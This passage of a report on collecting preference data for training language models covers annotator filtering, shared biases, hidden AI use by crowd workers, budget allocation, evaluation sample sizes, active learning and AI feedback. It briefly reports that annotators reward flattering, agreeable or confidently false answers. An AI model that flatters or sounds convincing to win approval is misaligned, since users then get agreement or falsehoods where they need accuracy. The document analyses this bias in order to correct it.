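However, the ratio may not measure stability, because prompts within a theme differ in how dangerous they are. An annotator who rates a question about the warning signs of self-harm at 10 and a request for methods at 90 will have a higher variance within the theme than one who rates both at 90. The second annotator will look more consistent while making fewer distinctions. Such differences could also explain why the "consistent" annotators were stricter.

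The effect of the filtering is also uncertain. In a simulation with five annotators per prompt, using only the consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, while using only the inconsistent half changed it on 11. Any change of annotators will reverse some close votes, and the simulation had no randomly chosen half for comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting annotators this way produces a better reward model.

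A filter like this could remove people who hold a genuine minority view. The people it drops are more permissive on average, so a developer who drops them may be settling a dispute about values in the name of data quality. Ghafouri and colleagues can reply that age, race, politics and other traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter doesn't seem to target a demographic group. But people with an unusual view of harm need not share any of those traits. Contradicting one's own rating of an identical item is much stronger evidence of noise than giving varied ratings within a theme or disagreeing with the majority.

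Repeating questions doesn't reveal whether annotators interpret a criterion differently. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will pass the consistency check. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators to find such differences.

### Errors that more annotators don't remove

The earlier majority-vote calculation assumed that annotators make their mistakes independently. The table compares that case with one in which the annotators share a bias. These annotators are right 85% of the time on four fifths of the pairs, but on the remaining fifth, a misleading feature, such as greater length, leads 70% of them to choose the worse answer.

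| | Independent errors | Shared bias on a fifth of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two annotators | 62.5% | 71% |
| Accuracy of one annotator | 75% | 74% |
| Accuracy of a majority of three | 84% | 79% |
| Accuracy of a majority of five | 90% | 81% |
| Accuracy of a very large majority | nearly 100% | 80% |

Members of the biased team agree with each other more often, so their data looks better. Paying for more votes hardly improves the data, because with enough votes the majority is wrong on every misleading pair.

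Lambert describes several such biases. Annotators may favour longer answers, certain formatting habits and answers that flatter or agree with them. An answer's opening can also influence them too much. Length and formatting biases are relatively easy to detect and correct during training, but few developers think to mention flattery in their instructions. It might help to have someone other than the prompt's author judge the answers, since people may be less swayed by answers that agree with someone else's opinions. Lambert treats this as an open question, and it is hard to arrange in a live conversation, where the same person needs to choose an answer and continue.

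Confident falsehoods can mislead a whole team in the same way, because annotators who don't know a fact and don't look it up can judge only how convincing the answer sounds. Bai and colleagues told their annotators that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only honest answers, which they believe explains some of their models' improvement in honesty. Wang and colleagues encouraged annotators to check claims online. They also let annotators reject both answers, an option that Yeh and colleagues recommend. Without it, an annotator facing two false answers has to choose on some basis other than truth.

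Rushing probably makes all these biases worse, because an annotator notices length and tone in seconds but may need minutes to check a claim. Poor pay or training can encourage annotators to rush.

The strength of the preferences that annotators report can also vary by vendor. In HelpSteer3, annotators from Scale AI mostly gave firm preferences, while those from Translated more often gave slight ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may have trained its annotators, perhaps unintentionally, to give stronger judgements, and that Translated's prompts may have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers. A developer that uses preference strength in training could mistake a vendor's rating habits for differences in the quality of its model's answers.

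### Annotators who use AI without saying so

An annotator can paste a task into a chatbot and submit the result. This may do little harm if the developer only needs a fact and the chatbot gets it right, but even a well-written answer is useless if the developer wants to know what people think.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of AI use by online research participants. It matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly with their submissions to research studies from December 2022 to February 2026. ChatGPT had supplied or substantially contributed to an answer in 7,100 of 712,930 submissions (1.0%), and the rate did not detectably rise over the period.

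Other estimates are much higher, partly because they count different things. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports on a survey in which about 800 Prolific users described their own AI use. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed Prolific and Mechanical Turk users about drones in mid-2025 and inferred AI use from signs such as pasted text. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes one laboratory's experience with its own studies.

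| Source | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Weekly ChatGPT users who had ever used it for a submission | 68% |
| Stanford Graduate School of Business | Prolific users who said they had used AI in some survey work | nearly a third |
| Xu and Malkin | Suspected AI use in one survey on Prolific | under 10% |
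| Xu and Malkin | Suspected AI use in the same survey on Mechanical Turk | over 80% |
| *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution* | Submissions with signs of AI use in one laboratory's studies | up to 45% |

AI could affect only 1% of submissions even if a third of workers have used it at some point. Mechanical Turk seems to be a much worse source than Prolific. Fully automated participants are a separate and so far small problem. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that researchers found very little evidence of AI agents on nearly all the platforms they tested. The suspicious answers probably came from older, cruder survey bots.

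The 1% figure is reassuring for ordinary research on Prolific, but preference data may be more exposed to AI use. Help from ChatGPT was more common in longer and better-paid tasks, and expert annotation is usually both. About half of the affected submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which are the usual formats of preference data. Prolific's AI detector doesn't cover these formats because it checks only free text. Sehgal and colleagues also measured only ChatGPT use, although 76.5% of the participants used another AI service more than once a month. But they studied only weekly ChatGPT users, which may have raised the rate.

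The top 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the affected submissions. Such workers will have little effect on a large study that takes a few minutes from each of thousands of people. But a project that gives months of work to 40 people from a similar population would include about two of them on average, and each might produce thousands of comparisons.

Workers had little to lose financially, because researchers approved 99.6% of the affected submissions for payment, including all 60 in which the instructions explicitly banned AI. Many buyers may not know what to look for. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 had noticed AI use. Their most common clues were a typical AI writing style and unusually fast work. Annotators who only compare responses leave no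 writing to examine unless they have to explain their choices.

Simple measures against AI use had mixed results. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin found no AI use in the version of their survey that asked people to avoid it. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste reduced AI use but lowered data quality. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes. This can reveal pasted text, but it can't detect an annotator who reads a chatbot's answer on another screen and clicks the same option.

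### What the usual checks miss

| Check | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden items with known answers | Guessing and misunderstood instructions | Errors on harder or more subjective items |
| Repeated items | Random or unstable answers | Mistakes that an annotator makes every time |
| Written reasons | Careless reading and wrong criteria | Influences the annotator doesn't notice; reasons from a chatbot |
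| Expert audit | Factual errors that need expertise to spot | Errors the experts share; errors in items they don't review |

Questions with known answers are good for screening out people who guess. To join the *HREF* project, candidates had to judge at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly, which someone guessing would do about 1% of the time. Those who passed still agreed with each other only 67% of the time, so passing an easy test is weak evidence of how well someone judges close comparisons. Small tests also measure accuracy poorly. An annotator who is right 75% of the time could easily score anywhere from 55% to 95% on 20 items, and a developer needs nearly 300 items to measure accuracy to within five percentage points.

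Repeating items is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of 10,000 judgements would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, with at least 20 other items before each repeat so that people don't remember their answer. This is practical for a small team working through thousands of items, but HelpSteer3's final dataset averages roughly 20 to 30 comparisons per annotator, so repeating 5% would test each person only once or twice.

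Requiring annotators to give written reasons for their choices makes careless work more difficult and gives reviewers something to read. Nvidia did this for both HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3. For the earlier set, researchers had a language model classify the reasons, and only 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned agreement with the user. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) takes this as a sign that the instructions kept annotators focused on substance. The low figures may also show that people rarely recognise such influences or admit to them. Measuring how often longer answers win among pairs of similar accuracy would be a better test of a preference for length.

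An expert audit can find errors that a whole team shares, but it is expensive. On the earlier assumptions of $150 an hour, half an hour per item and 40% overhead, auditing 200 of 10,000 comparisons would cost $21,000. If the experts found 20 errors, the developer could estimate that between 6% and 14% of the whole set was wrong. Correcting those 20 would still leave perhaps a thousand errors in the set.

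A developer can catch more errors by sending experts the suspicious items first. Yeh and colleagues describe a method that flags human labels that disagree with the scores of several reward models. Models trained on the cleaned data did significantly better than those trained on the original. But if the reward models learned a bias toward long answers from similar annotators, the method will miss the mistakes that bias causes, so experts should also check some items chosen at random.

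## How should a fixed budget be spent?

A team that can afford fewer than about 1,000 training examples should usually buy demonstrations. A team with a larger budget should spend most of it on comparisons, and one annotator per pair is normally enough. Choosing pairs carefully has cut the number of labels needed by a factor of six or more in some experiments, but several established selection methods did worse than picking pairs at random.

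### Demonstrations or comparisons?

Raghavendra and colleagues tested how to split a fixed budget between demonstrations and comparisons in more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs. They trained models on four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems. Most runs used Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 7B, and every model had fewer than 10 billion parameters. In each run, they trained a base model on demonstrations and then used DPO to train it on comparisons. The budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, with demonstrations making up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the total.

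Demonstrations alone did best below about 1,000 examples, but with more data, mixtures with a larger share of comparisons tended to do better. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with 75%. The larger set's 13,750 extra demonstrations brought no visible benefit, even though it also had 1,250 more comparisons.

Training only on comparisons, with no demonstrations, worked badly. Small models barely improved on any task. Larger ones eventually got better at summarising and following instructions, but made only modest progress in mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 of the mathematics answers and found that the base model often replied with a bare number or phrase. DPO penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, so the model had trouble learning to work step by step. When less than 10% of the budget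 was spent on demonstrations before the comparisons, results on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, improved by 15 to 20%. Even so, the best mixture gave only modestly better mathematics results than demonstrations alone.

### Dividing $10,000

These shares are percentages of examples, not of dollars. Suppose a demonstration costs $2 and a comparison costs $1. A team that spends 10% of a $10,000 budget on demonstrations and the rest on comparisons gets 500 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons, so demonstrations make up only about 5% of the examples. The table shows what a team could buy under other plans, and what happens if demonstrations cost ten times as much as comparisons.

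| Plan for $10,000, with comparisons at $1 | Demonstrations at $2 | Demonstrations at $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the money on demonstrations | 500 demonstrations, 9,000 comparisons | 100 demonstrations, 9,000 comparisons |
| Demonstrations are 10% of examples | 909 demonstrations, 8,182 comparisons | 526 demonstrations, 4,737 comparisons |
| Demonstrations are 25% of examples | 2,000 demonstrations, 6,000 comparisons | 769 demonstrations, 2,308 comparisons |
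| Demonstrations only | 5,000 demonstrations | 1,000 demonstrations |

If a demonstration costs ten times as much as a comparison, the same 10% of the budget buys only 100 demonstrations, which may be too few when the base model does the task in the wrong format. Making demonstrations a tenth of the examples would take more than half the budget. The team should therefore buy as many demonstrations as the model needs to learn the format, and spend the rest of the budget on comparisons.

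Raghavendra and colleagues replotted their results for mathematics and instruction following at price ratios of 10:1, 5:1, 2:1, 1:1 and 1:5. At most of these ratios, once the model had some initial demonstrations, further money was better spent on comparisons. Demonstrations were the better purchase only when the budget was small or when they cost much less than comparisons.

Careful human work costs more than $1 or $2 an item. At the earlier estimate of $17.50 each, $10,000 buys 571 demonstrations. The same money could instead buy about 760 comparisons if three people judge each pair. Both totals fall in the range where demonstrations alone did best, so $10,000 is a small budget for this kind of data.

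The experiment has limits that affect the advice. Some of the data was synthetic, including mathematics answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and GPT-4o also judged the summaries and the helpful answers. Nobody has shown that the same proportions hold for much larger models. Raghavendra and colleagues also used offline methods, which train on a fixed set of comparisons, so they probably underestimated the benefit of fresh comparisons. On the other hand, judging the data by a single training run leaves out the value of reusing demonstrations to train the next model.

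A team that starts with a fine-tuned open model may need few demonstrations of its own, because the model can already answer in a sensible format. The team would still need demonstrations for any skill or format the model lacks.

### One judgement each, or several?

A budget for three judgements can buy one judgement on each of three pairs of answers, or three judgements on one pair. For training, labelling three pairs is usually better. Suppose each annotator independently picks the better answer 75% of the time. If a label that is always right gives 1 bit of information, the first judgement on a pair gives 0.19 bits, the second adds 0.14 and the third adds 0.11. Three judgements on one pair therefore give 0.45 bits, about a fifth less than the 0.57 bits from one judgement on each of three pairs. Labelling three pairs also provides three times as many prompts and answers for training.

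Real annotations show the same decline. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) predicted how one annotator would label the emotion in a line of dialogue, given other annotators' labels. They measured error with the same kind of logarithmic loss that reward models use. In three datasets, the second label they added reduced the loss by only 32% to 38% as much as the first. In one dataset, the first label reduced the loss by 0.583 and the second by 0.221. In another, the reductions were 0.180 and 0.069. The size of the decline may differ for comparisons of chatbot answers.

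Research on search engines offers a closer test of what happens in training. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) kept the total number of labels fixed and varied how many relevant passages were labelled for each query. Labelling one passage for every query gave better top results than labelling four passages for a quarter of the queries. However, the extra labels marked additional passages rather than giving second opinions on the same one.

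A majority vote makes each label more accurate, as shown in the previous section, but training a reward model on thousands of pairs also averages out random errors. Repeated judgements are more useful when a single wrong label could do harm, or when the team wants to know how opinions are split. A team that already has several judgements per pair can train on each one separately instead of taking a vote, as *Diverging Preferences* did.

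New items may also be expensive. If an expert has to write each prompt, it can make sense to get more than one judgement from it. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the number of annotators that estimates an average most precisely for the money:

annotators per item = √((cost of a new item / cost of a judgement) × (variance between judges of the same item / variance between items))

Suppose a new prompt costs $20, a judgement costs $5 and the two variances are equal. The formula gives √(20/5) = 2 annotators per prompt. If prompts are free, it gives less than one, so the team should use one annotator per prompt.

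### How many comparisons an evaluation needs

An evaluation asks how often people prefer a new model's answers to those of an old one. The result is a win rate, and its margin of error depends on the number of independent comparisons:

comparisons needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

Here p is the win rate, and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. Near a win rate of 50%, a margin of five percentage points takes about 385 comparisons and a margin of two points about 2,400. Halving the margin quadruples the cost. At roughly $4.40 for a comparison with one judge, 385 comparisons cost about $1,700 and 2,400 cost about $10,500, which is more than the whole budget in the example above.

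Those numbers are too low for a team that wants to be fairly sure of noticing an improvement. If the true win rate is 55%, a test with 385 comparisons will produce a result whose margin of error excludes 50% only about half the time. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for a 90% chance of detection:

comparisons needed ≈ 2.63 / (win rate − 0.5)²

| True win rate | Comparisons to measure it within its distance from 50% | Comparisons for a 90% chance of detecting it |
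|---|---|---|
| 60% | 96 | 263 |
| 55% | 385 | 1,051 |
| 52% | 2,400 | about 6,600 |

The last column excludes ties, so if annotators call a fifth of the pairs ties, detecting a 55% win rate takes about 1,300 judgements in total.

Competing models often differ only slightly. Lee examined 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, the public comparison site now called Arena, each with at least 200 non-tied judgements. In six pairs, the win rate was within ten points of 50%, and a typical pair of these needed about 500 judgements to show a clear winner. A test of 200 judgements that finds no clear winner is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good.

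Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements to estimate the difference before paying for the full test. A pilot of that size can identify a large difference but can't measure a small one. If the new model wins 56% of 50 pilot comparisons, the formula gives a total of about 730 comparisons for the full test. But the true win rate could easily be anywhere from 42% to 70%, so that total is unreliable. It is safer to decide the smallest improvement worth having and pay for enough comparisons to detect it.

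Lee also recommends standard prompts for teams that mainly want to rank models. Win rates varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions. But the paper's figures don't fit Lee's further claim that MT-Bench produces larger differences between models. The median distance from a 50% win rate was 28.5 points on MT-Bench and 32.1 on Chatbot Arena, though the sets of models differed. Fixed questions are also a poor guide to performance on requests unlike them.

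### When comparisons are not independent

The formulas assume that every comparison adds a fresh piece of evidence. Comparisons from the same annotator overlap, because a person who likes long answers will keep favouring the wordier model. The usual correction is:

effective comparisons = total / (1 + (comparisons per annotator − 1) × correlation)

Spreading a fixed number of comparisons over more annotators makes an evaluation more precise, although the team has to recruit and train the extra people. Suppose 12 annotators judge 200 pairs each, and the correlation between two judgements by the same person is only 0.02. Their 2,400 comparisons give about as much information as 480 independent ones, which raises the margin of error from 2 points to about 4.5. If 48 annotators judge 50 pairs each instead, the 2,400 comparisons give about as much information as 1,200 independent ones.

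### When an evaluation needs many annotators per item

To estimate a win rate, a team should normally use a new prompt for each judgement. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the same conclusion from an older set of human ratings. Rating a set of documents once produced more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The data contained only three ratings per item, so the researchers could not test large groups of annotators.

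Some evaluations compare a model's labels with human labels, for instance on whether comments are toxic. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide the human labels in such a test between covering more items and having more annotators label each item. They built a simulator and fitted it to real collections of human labels. In each simulation, one model answered like the human population and the second was a noisier version of the first. They varied the total number of labels from 100 to 50,000 and the number of annotators per item from 1 to 500, and looked for the smallest total needed to tell which model was better.

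The best way to spend a fixed budget depended on what the test measured. One test checked how often a model matched the annotators' majority answer. Another compared the full spread of answers, so a 51% majority and a 95% majority counted as different results.

| Human labels | Matching the majority | Matching the spread of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 labels, 1 per item | 1,000 labels, 120 per item |
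| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 labels, 1 per item | 500 labels, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness across 21 countries | 2,500 labels, 2 per item | 1,000 labels, 140 per item |
| Point of view of tweets about jobs | 250 labels, 1 per item | 250 labels, 40 per item |
| Job changes mentioned in tweets | 500 labels, 100 per item | 250 labels, 240 per item |

One or two annotators per item were best for matching the majority in four of the five cases. Matching the spread of opinion took far more annotators per item but fewer labels in total. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) concludes that the usual one to five annotators per item are often too few, and that about 1,000 labels can be enough if they are divided well.

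Projects should not copy the larger group sizes directly. A thousand labels at 120 per item cover only eight comments, and 250 at 240 per item cover one. This can work in the simulator because every item comes from the same simple distribution, but eight real comments can't represent the many ways people are rude. The simulator also takes more answers from each model whenever it adds annotators, which gives large groups another advantage. Pandita and colleagues had no budget to test their results on newly collected data. A test of whether a model reflects divided opinion probably needs ten or more annotators per item, but it also needs enough items to cover the subject.

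A follow-up paper, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), suggests that even the total budgets are too low. It accounted for the same people judging many items, which raised both the budget and the number of annotators required. For the chatbot safety conversations, the best number of annotators per item rose from 40 to 100 on one measure of error.

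### Volume or selection?

Many pairs of answers do little to improve a reward model because it can already predict which answer people will prefer. With active learning, developers try to avoid paying for those labels by using the model's uncertainty to choose which pairs people judge next.

One way to measure uncertainty is to train several versions of the reward model's final layers, each from a different random start, and compare their predictions. If every version gives answer A a 50% chance of winning, the versions already agree, so one more label will change little. If half of them give it 90% and the other half 10%, the average is still 50%, but a label will show which half is wrong. Selecting pairs by disagreement between versions favours the second kind of pair.

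Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this method in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). For each prompt, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote 16 answers, giving 120 possible pairs. They requested a label for the pair on which 100 versions of the reward model disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the resulting model matched one trained by ordinary RLHF on 200,000.

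Selection accounts for only part of this tenfold saving. The new method updated the reward model and the language model after every 64 labels, while ordinary RLHF collected all its labels from the starting model. Frequent updates without selection also did much better than ordinary RLHF. A larger reward model supplied the labels, so the experiment did not have to wait for people. Fifty annotators taking five minutes per pair would need ten minutes for each batch of 64, and a vendor that delivers data once a week could not support such frequent updates. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but they extrapolate this from tests with at most 200,000.

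### Savings and failures in one experiment

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared selection methods under the same conditions. Thirty open models answered about 60,000 prompts, each method chose two answers per prompt, and a large language model, rather than people, judged nearly all the chosen pairs. The study then used each method's comparisons to fine-tune a model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the gain over the starting model in percentage points, averaged over four tests for the fine-tuned model and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

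| How the method chose each pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty about the winner (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that both looked good (DTS) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One that looked good and one that looked bad (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A large Qwen model's answer over a small one's, with no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

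The methods that selected for large gaps in quality between responses needed the fewest comparisons. Models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 of these comparisons were better than models fine-tuned on 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed more varied data, and matched the results of training on the full original dataset only with about 40,000 selected comparisons.

Choosing the most uncertain pairs gave worse fine-tuning results than choosing at random, and made no clear difference to the reward model. Pairing two good answers failed for both fine-tuning and the reward model. Melikidze and colleagues explain that such pairs give DPO little contrast to learn from, even when the method finds excellent answers.

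The last row complicates the case for saving human labour through selection. The team obtained the best fine-tuned model without any judgements, by assuming that the larger Qwen model always wrote the better answer. The same assumption produced a poor reward model and worked badly with two alternatives to DPO, so it is not a general substitute for labels. But when two answers differ greatly in quality, their order is often predictable, and a person who confirms it may add little. The experiment supports training on pairs with large quality gaps, but it does not show that people should label them.

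By contrast, the earlier paper *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that pairs with small predicted differences were more useful, and that more of the budget should go into early rounds. It also used simulated labels. The findings may depend on where the answers come from, because answers from thirty models of very different sizes differ much more than one model's own attempts.

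*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for choosing which pairs of a model's own answers to label. The method picked the prompts the model was most uncertain about, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap in reward. Across models of up to 7 billion parameters, it had no consistent advantage over random choice and took about 20 times as long per round. It did help Gemma-2B, the most fragile model in the study. Some runs with random pairs on harmlessness data badly damaged that model's general abilities, and selection prevented this. The study tested only one selection method, and AI judges supplied the labels.

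Selecting uncertain pairs can also reduce the number of labels by more than it reduces their total cost, because these pairs tend to be close or difficult, so people take longer to judge them and disagree more often. A method that halves the number of comparisons but doubles the time per comparison saves no money. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* acknowledges that it did not account for these differences in difficulty.

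Liu and colleagues used a simpler guide to choose which pairs to label, the reward model's mistakes. They tested the model on pairs that people had already judged, then searched a large pool for similar ones, retrieving eight for each wrong prediction but only one for a correct prediction made with 90% confidence. Language models labelled the new pairs, but a small team could send them to people instead. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs gave almost no improvement, whereas 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the data, were enough to train a model that beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

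Evaluation prompts need to be chosen differently, because a team that tests its model only on uncertain or difficult prompts won't learn how it performs for users. Lee proves that when the difference between two models is spread evenly over many kinds of prompt, no way of dividing the judgements among them is substantially better than sampling each kind in proportion to its frequency.

### The order of decisions for a small team

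The team should budget for the test first, because without it they can't tell whether their other spending worked. With a $10,000 budget, a test that can detect a 55% win rate would cost about $4,600. One that can only detect a win rate of 60% or more would cost about $1,150. The team should set aside random prompts for the test and keep them out of training.

Next, the team should work out how many training examples it can buy with the remaining money. The cheaper test leaves $8,850, enough for about 505 demonstrations at $17.50 each, so a team starting from a base model should buy only demonstrations. With a $50,000 budget, it could afford the more sensitive test, 1,000 demonstrations and nearly 6,400 comparisons with one judge each. A team whose starting model already answers in the right format could spend much of the demonstration money on comparisons instead.

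The team can then decide how many people should judge each training pair. One person is a sensible default, with two or three on a small random sample to measure agreement. If agreement is poor, clearer instructions will probably help more than extra judgments on every pair.

Selecting which pairs to label comes last because it needs a reward model good enough for its uncertainty to be useful or its weaknesses recognisable. The team should choose its first few thousand comparisons at random. After that, it can divide one batch equally between random and selected pairs, train a model on each half and compare the results, counting annotators' hours as well as labels. If the selected half is no better, the team should return to random choice, which takes less engineering.

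## How much of the human work can AI feedback replace?

A language model can make most of the comparisons in a preference dataset, and in recent studies its labels cost around a hundredth as much as human ones. People still write the instructions, supply verified examples to guide the model and check the results. In three projects that divided the work this way, the human share of the judgements ranged from under 1% to 37%.

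### How a model makes a comparison

The developer gives the model instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the user's request and two answers labelled 1 and 2. *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, published in 2023 and revised in 2024, measured the model's preference by the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token. If those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the label is 60% for the first answer and 40% for the second, and a reward model can train directly on these fractions.

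Models, especially small ones, tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. The model's choices were consistently closer to people's when it wrote out its reasons first, while detailed instructions and worked examples helped only on some tasks.

The study then trained one model on AI feedback and another on human feedback, and had people judge their outputs. Evaluators preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to those of a supervised baseline 71% of the time, and the human-feedback model's 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Evaluators rated 88% of the AI-feedback model's answers to sensitive requests harmless, compared with 76% of the human-feedback model's.

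AI feedback can also solve the problem of comparisons going stale as the model changes. Instead of training a reward model, the researchers had a language model rate each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, so they needed no fresh labels. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a model trained with a reward model that had learned from the same language model's judgments.

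### The price gap

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* put the price of an AI comparison at $0.06, about a tenth of the human price. The gap has since widened. In February 2025, Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0011 for GPT-4o to compare two mathematics answers and $0.0023 for it to write one. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues used models to write the prompts and both answers and to choose between the answers, for one to two cents per example.

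| Item | Date | Human price | AI price | Human price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two summaries, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | 2023 | $0.67 | $0.06 | 11 |
| Preference example, Banerjee and colleagues | 2026 | $1.30 | $0.010 to $0.019 | 67 to 127 |
| Hate-speech label, Hakimi and colleagues | 2026 | $0.083 | $0.001 | about 77 |
| Typical comparison, Lambert | 2026 | $1 to over $10 | under $0.01 | over 100 |

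The most capable models cost more, particularly when a developer takes a vote over many attempts. Liu and colleagues, for example, could not afford large numbers of votes from OpenAI's o3. But smaller models are cheap enough for repeated voting, and the one to two cents that Banerjee and colleagues spent covered 32 votes on every pair.

### What the same money buys

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a larger volume of cheap data can make up for its possibly lower quality. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on either human or synthetic preference data, first training them to imitate the preferred answers and then applying DPO. For $1,000 they could train on 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

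At every budget tested for both sources, from $100 to $1,000, synthetic data did as well as human data or better. Most of its benefit came within the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off or declined. Human data never caught up on summaries, and on helpfulness it caught up only at $13,000, for two of the three models. Training on a small amount of human data lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's win rate on summaries from 41% to 20% with 230 examples, and it took about 6,000 examples to recover.

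The human price is a rough estimate based on a 2022 project that spent at least $60,000 on crowd workers, and it covers only their labour. A different price would probably not change the result. If it takes 10,000 human examples to match what $400 of synthetic data achieves, each human example would have to cost at most four cents to compete.

The experiment is better evidence about which dataset to buy than about whether humans or AI judge better. A fine-tuned model from 2024 wrote the synthetic answers, while the human summary comparisons date from 2020 and compare summaries written by much weaker models. Since training began by imitating the preferred answers, some of the synthetic data's advantage probably came from better-written answers. A language model judged the results. Two of the researchers checked it on 50 comparisons per task, and it agreed with them about as often as they agreed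 with each other.

Splitting a $13,000 budget between human and synthetic data, with 95% to 99% going to human data, almost always gave worse results than spending it all on the better source. On summaries, Llama-3.1-8B won 52% to 56% of the time with a mixture, 59% with human data alone and 72% with synthetic data alone. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* also found that combining human and AI feedback was no better than using human feedback alone. *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) got good results from training reward models on roughly equal mixtures, but found that seven synthetic pairs for every real one could make the models worse.

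### A direct test on hate speech

Hakimi and colleagues compared human and model labels on the same German TikTok comments, whose labelling costs appeared earlier. The task was classification and involved no preferences. Annotators and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered the same two questions, one about the comment's topic and one about hostility. The researchers trained four small classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the majority judgement of three to six people. The table gives macro-F1, which weights hostile and other comments equally as classes and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

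| Training labels | Cost | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base | german-bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 human | $316 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 | 0.740 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 | 0.736 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.718 |

Model labels were about as useful as the same number of human labels. When trained on the larger set of model labels, three of the four classifiers beat the versions trained on human labels, at about a tenth of the cost.

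Human work on the instructions made this possible. In a pilot with a single overall question, annotators barely agreed, so the researchers split the question in two. The same change helped GPT-5.2, which flagged 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile when given the single question and 34%, close to the human rate, when given two.

Even after the change, GPT-5.2 flagged comments on border control 49 percentage points more often than people did, and an open model did so 55 points more often. Classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when wrong. Those trained on GPT-5.2's labels made 11% to 30% of their errors with over 90% confidence, compared with 2% to 14% for those trained on human labels. With model labels, a moderation team that reviews only low-confidence cases would therefore miss more of the errors.

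The result probably carries over best to individual rubric items, which are also narrow questions with written definitions. It probably carries over less well to choosing between two chatbot answers, because that means weighing several qualities at once, and nobody can write down every trade-off in advance.

### Sending selected items to people

Routing means giving people only the items where their judgement is likely to improve the final model. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a version that Ai2, a non-profit research institute, built from more than 10,000 pairs that both people and GPT-4 had labelled.

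The researchers built many versions of this dataset, each with a different selection of human and GPT-4 labels. They trained a reward model on each version and recorded its score on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. They also counted the human-labeled pairs in each version that had certain traits, such as a long prompt or two similar answers, and fitted a formula that predicts the score from these counts. They could then simulate new ways of dividing the work without training a model each time, and choose the one with the highest predicted score.

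The best mixture of human and AI labels used human labels for about 37% of the pairs and beat the fully human dataset. Human judgement helped most on prompts that were moderately sensitive or moderately complex. Miranda suggests that simple examples may not need human labels, while the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for models.

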